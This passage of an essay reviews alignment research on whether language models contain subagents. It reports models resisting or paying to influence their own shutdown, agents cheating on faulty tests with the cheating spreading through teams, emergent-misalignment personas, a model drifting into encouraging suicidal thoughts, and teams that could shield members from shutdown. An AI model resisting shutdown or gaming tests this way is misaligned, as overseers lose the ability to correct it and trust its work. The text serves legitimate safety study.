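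*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) mapped 275 roles in three models. The roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the Assistant, with reviewers and consultants at one end and ghosts and bards at the other. Steering the models away from the Assistant made them more willing to claim other identities, and steering further often made them sound mystical. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, a model drifted away from the Assistant without being steered and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Limiting how far its activity could move along this axis reduced the harm. The drift would fit either a coalition of subagents whose relative influence was shifting or a single character gradually adapting to the conversation.

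Other results favor the view that a model is a single speaker playing roles rather than several subagents. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared a small model's internal features when it answered as the Assistant, played a character such as a janitor or a dog, and wrote a story. At the three depths they examined, the Assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 features with the played characters, but only 1, 7 and 4 with stories. Strengthening certain features made the Assistant break character to comment on how to play the role.

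Characters and the Assistant also influence each other in training. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that after models were fine-tuned on third-person stories about people, the Assistant took on traits from the characters it resembled. The model may use some of the same machinery to represent the Assistant and the characters, which is a simpler explanation than separate agents learning from each other, though that is also possible.

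The best candidate for a harmful subagent comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, makes it malicious on unrelated topics. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) compared models' internal features before and after such training. A "toxic persona" feature most strongly controlled the malicious behavior and could be used to predict which models would show it. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior.

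One component that affects so many topics is more like a Waluigi than anything in the pooling theorem. Still, the results don't show that it has beliefs or makes plans, and a general disposition to be nasty would have the same effects. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training can also damage the model's ability to keep characters distinct and coherent. To the extent that this happens, no hidden character has taken over.

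### Competing tendencies

A model might also contain parts that want different things at the same time. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 252 choices between losing a goal and causing a harm. They had already scored the goals for importance and the harms for severity by asking the model to compare goals with each other and harms with each other. The log-odds of the model choosing the harm rose with the goal's importance and fell with the harm's severity, and the two effects were additive. This additive rule explained 56% of the variation in held-out choices. Letting the effect of a goal depend on the harm raised this only to 59%.

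Logarithmic pooling predicts addition on the log-odds scale if one part protects goals and another avoids harm. We would also expect addition from a single agent weighing benefits against costs, so the finding doesn't distinguish between the two descriptions. Neither works well with fixed weights, because the harmful share of the model's clear decisions rose from 52% to 85% when the researchers kept the scenarios the same but required it to act through a software tool instead of describing its next step.

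*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's. Researchers could predict from Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity which side would win with 97% accuracy, and steering raised obedience to the developer from 13% to 53%. The model therefore carries a usable signal about the conflict, but this does not show that it contains subagents. The conflict is between the developer and the user, and any system that has to follow one of two instructions must somehow register which one it is following.

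### Voices in a chain of reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the result can read like a debate. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) used another AI model to count the perspectives in such texts. That model found five in the reasoning on a chemistry problem, including a skeptic who rechecked assumptions. Texts from reasoning models contained more self-directed questions and changes of perspective than texts from ordinary models, even at similar lengths. Strengthening a feature associated with surprise in conversation ("Oh!") raised a small model's accuracy on an arithmetic game from 27.1% to 54.8%.

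The debate-like style clearly helps, but the same steering also made the model check its work more often, as a single careful person would. The researchers validated their method on transcripts of human debates, where its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the actual number. That test can't show whether a text with five voices comes from five agents or from one author imagining a conversation. The voices also share an aim, since training rewards all of them for the same correct answer.

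Testing these methods on a model known to contain several agents' habits would help. In *Latent Agents*, Yi, Mueller and Lee (2026) provide something close to this. They trained one model to carry out internally a debate that had previously required several models, and found separate regions of its activity that they could use to control the different debaters. Researchers could look for equally separate regions in models that haven't been trained on debates. If changing one region altered a consistent set of aims across many situations and left the model's other aims alone, the result would be much harder to explain as a single agent with adjustable traits.

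## What do these theories imply for AI alignment?

Nobody knows yet whether trained networks contain subagents. But several ideas in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, draw on theories of composite agents and don't depend on whether networks contain them. The most developed of these ideas would use gaps in an agent's preferences, like the pizza committee's, to keep it from resisting shutdown.

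### Agents that allow shutdown

An AI system can usually achieve more of its goal by staying on, so it may have a reason to stop people from switching it off. Complete preferences make this hard to avoid. Suppose a money-making agent is indifferent between shutting down today and running until Friday to earn $1. If it could earn $2 instead, it must prefer running until Friday to shutting down today. It can be indifferent at only one amount, and at any other amount it has a reason to either prevent shutdown or cause it.

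Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have no preference between any two trajectories (courses of events) in which they run for different lengths of time. They would still have preferences between trajectories of the same length. For example, if an agent will run until Friday either way, it would prefer earning $2 to earning $1. Preference is defined here only by behavior, so an agent prefers an option if it always chooses it and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses each.

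Such an agent might seem likely to resist shutdown half the time. Thornley's answer is that outside training, a competent agent is never certain when shutdown will come, so its actions only change the odds. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, give an example in which a language model is summarizing a legal case. It can spend some of its time on a script that makes a later shutdown more likely:

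| | Chance of late shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No script** | 35% | 3 | 9 | 5.1 |
| **Script** | 75% | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

A model that maximized its expected score would write the script. Thornley's agent acts like a committee with one member for each possible shutdown time. Each member cares only about the score if shutdown comes at its own time. The script lowers the score by two points for both members, so both vote against it.

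Thornley proves that agents will be neutral in this sense if they also meet a few other conditions. The main one is that an agent with no preference between several prizes won't give up resources to change its odds of getting each one. For example, someone who would be happy with any flavor of ice cream won't pay to change the odds in a random draw between flavors. Resisting shutdown nearly always uses time or computing power, so a neutral agent will nearly always allow shutdown. The exceptions include cases where surviving a shutdown attempt would show the agent that it is powerful and can therefore expect a higher score. In those cases, the committee's members may disagree, and the theorem doesn't apply.

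A neutral agent can also be reckless. Suppose it can earn $1 today by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 tomorrow if it is still running. Stealing makes shutdown tonight 99% likely, and working makes it 1% likely. Working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3, but a neutral agent steals, because stealing earns it a dollar more whether or not it is shut down tonight. Thornley replies that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it, which works if they notice the theft.

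### Training and testing neutrality

To train agents this way, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, have them repeat the same task and reduce the reward for lengths they have already chosen often. Their agents collect coins on a grid and can press a button that delays shutdown. The reward for a coin is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length, N is the number of earlier runs of that length, i is the number of the current run, k is the number of possible lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.9, there are two lengths and the first run was long, the reward is multiplied by 0.95 if the second run is also long and by 1.05 if it is short. Alternating would earn the most, but the agent can't tell which run it is in. The best it can do is choose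 the length at random, then collect as many coins as it can. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximizes this reward does both.

Those first agents looked up each move in a table, but Cullen and colleagues also tested the method on agents controlled by neural networks. On new grids, agents trained this way scored 0.75 to 0.77 for how randomly they chose between lengths, compared with 0 for conventionally trained agents. A score of 1 is equivalent to a fair coin toss. The agents trained with the new method also collected 74% of the coins available for their chosen length, while the conventional agents collected 64% to 67%.

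The team then trained four language models to choose randomly between certain shutdown times, and tested them on choices like the one about the script. In October 2026 it replaced its earlier language-model results, because the order of the options had partly caused them. The new version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports how often models paid to influence shutdown, both in the main test and in one where doing so raised the expected score only slightly:

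| | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, new training | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, new training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-14B** | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| **Gemma 4 12B** | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| **Granite 4.2 8B** | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| **gpt-oss-20b** | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The new training clearly has an effect that randomness alone doesn't explain. Randomness would push Qwen's rate toward 50%, not below it, and all four models still influenced shutdown at least 94% of the time when this improved their score for a given shutdown time. But a neutral agent would never accept a lower score to influence shutdown, and on the main test these models still did so about two thirds of the time or more. The experiments support the training method much better than they support the claim that the models it produces are safe.

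### If the gaps close

The plan also works only if the gaps last. *Why Not Subagents?* concludes that gaps can't be used to make AI systems safe unless someone finds a way around its argument that agents will fill them. For example, an agent might prefer earning $2 by Friday to earning $1 by Friday, but be unable to rank either against shutting down today. By sometimes giving up the $1 to shut down early, and sometimes preventing an early shutdown to get the $2, it could exchange some chance of $1 for a chance of $2, much as John and David did with their contract over pizza. An agent that filled its gaps this way would sometimes cause its own shutdown and sometimes prevent it, so Thornley's guarantee would no longer hold.

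Thornley replies that an agent can avoid losses by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but an engineer only needs it to be possible. That seems right, but agents that can keep the gaps in their preferences won't necessarily do so. The experiments don't settle whether they will, because none of them let a model change its own preferences.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that neutrality makes an agent give up too much. On the grid, a neutral agent presses the delay button half the time, even if pressing it would yield a thousand times as many coins. He also doubts that the shutdown problem is as hard as Thornley thinks, because a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares even moderately about people's wishes would take the request seriously. This is a good reply if the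 agent does care, but Thornley intends neutrality as a safeguard in case it doesn't.

The evidence on whether existing models resist shutdown is mixed. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved math problems and learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced the rate to 2% or less in two of them but only to 72% in the third, Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply.

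Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, drop a different VNM axiom, continuity. Their agent treats shutdown instructions as an absolute priority, which no amount of other work can outweigh. This satisfies the requirements in their model, but such a priority is awkward under uncertainty. If the agent cares about the probability of obeying, raising that probability by even one in a billion would outweigh everything else it does.

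### Adding up ratings

AI systems that serve many people face Harsanyi's problem of combining their aims. Developers commonly show people two answers, ask which is better, train a reward model to predict their choices, and use that model to train a chatbot. In the standard version, the reward model scores each answer, and the first answer's score minus the second's is the log-odds that a rater will prefer the first.

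Pooling everyone's ratings amounts to adding up votes. If raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted average win rate match its actual average. Answers with higher scores always have higher predicted averages, so the model ranks answers by how often they win.

Suppose 60 raters like blunt answers best and gentle ones least, 40 have the opposite tastes, and everyone puts a mixed answer in the middle. The blunt answer wins 60% of its comparisons, the mixed one 50% and the gentle one 40%, so a chatbot that maximizes its win rate will always be blunt. The result also depends on which answers are in the data. If the developer adds a clumsier mixed answer that everyone ranks just below the original, the original beats the new one every time, which raises its win rate to 67%, above the blunt answer's 60%.

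The ratings don't measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Suppose each person's favorite answer is worth 1 to them and their least favorite 0. With the same votes, the mixed answer has the highest total utility if it is worth 0.8 to everyone, but the blunt answer does if the mixed one is worth 0.5. Maximizing Nash welfare, the product of utilities, would select the mixed answer in both cases, because the blunt answer gives 40 people a utility of 0, which makes the product 0. But to use this rule, a developer would need to measure the strength of people's preferences and decide what counts as zero for each person. The proofs that the rule limits envy also don't directly apply, since they concern goods that people divide, while everyone here gets the same chatbot.

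A proportional rule would make the chatbot blunt in 60% of conversations and gentle in 40%. The rule uses only each rater's favorite option, and it maximizes Nash welfare if blunt and gentle are the only two options. This is reasonable for tone, though letting users choose would be better. The same rule would be terrible for dangerous requests. If 5% of raters approved of giving instructions for making a poison, the chatbot would give them in 5% of the conversations where someone asked.

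### Answers that people can't rank

Raters usually have to pick one answer even if they can't compare the two. Suppose a rater can't rank a blunt answer against a gentle one and picks each half the time. The reward model gives them equal scores. If someone then corrects a typo in the blunt answer, the rater prefers the corrected version to the original but still can't rank it against the gentle answer. No set of scores can represent these preferences, just as none could represent the preferences among the egg, the egg with a dollar and the wedding album.

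Benavoli and colleagues prove that forcing a rational person to make such choices makes her look irrational, because she may choose differently the next time. In their model, an AI system that learns from a fully rational person always does best to remain under her supervision. If she seems less than rational, it will remain supervised only if it takes account of its uncertainty about what she wants.

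Letting raters answer "I can't compare these" would help, but the system also has to be able to use that answer. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that systems designed as optimizers can't use it. A weighted sum of objectives gives every option a number, so it treats all options as comparable. A list of Pareto optimal options doesn't distinguish incomparable options from exact ties. Developers could tell them apart by improving one answer slightly and asking the raters again, since a small improvement breaks a tie but often leaves incomparable options incomparable.

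### Pressure to have simple goals

Wei Dai's worry that easy mergers would pressure AI systems to simplify their goals is more speculative. This could happen even if it left every system worse off. Suppose a system gets a value of 1 if nobody merges. Merging gives it 20% more resources, but the simplified goal captures only 80% of what it cares about, so it ends up with 0.96. It will still join if the others would otherwise merge without it and leave it with 0.7. Every other system could face the same choice. If the simplified goal captured 90% of what the system cares about, merging would be worth 1.08, which is better than if nobody merged.

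If Ngo is right that systems can't easily read each other's goals, simplifying a goal may not make merging much easier. His coalitions bargain over procedures, so their members also wouldn't have to write down everything they value. Both sides' arguments are conjecture. The numbers above show that the worry is consistent, but nobody has measured anything like them in real systems.

### Do good parts make a good whole?

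The three judges in the contract case showed that a group can hold inconsistent views even if each member is consistent. There is also experimental evidence that AI agents that mostly follow a rule when working alone can break it when working together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code would fail. They could submit correct code or report the fault, but their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

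When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of past work, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of 172 agents (34%) who saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Vaid tested networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents were silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. In a smaller experiment with a cheater on the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two.

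These experiments show that exposure causes cheating, because Vaid controlled what the agents saw. They don't show that teams have aims of their own. The cheating rate in the first round of the team experiments, before there was anything to copy, was 33%, but Vaid traced this to a sentence that said code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Lone agents who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. A cheat in the record suggests to other agents that cheating is allowed, but it also shows them how to pass an otherwise impossible test.

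The spread also has limits. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not, but the difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. On the second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. All the tasks involved programming, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so it is unclear how often cheating would spread in ordinary use.

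Testing agents one at a time can miss how they behave in a group, and no general theory predicts which good traits they will keep there. Kulveit has called for a formal theory of agents at several levels, which would treat both a group and its members as agents and describe how each affects the other.

Thornley's proposal shows why such a theory would be useful. A neutral agent won't use resources to delay its own shutdown, but it may use them to delay a teammate's. If the teammate's help improves the agent's work no matter when the agent itself is shut down, every member of the agent's internal committee will vote to protect the teammate, and the teammate may protect the agent for the same reason. Each agent would then pass a test of neutrality about its own shutdown, even though the team would resist the shutdown of any member.
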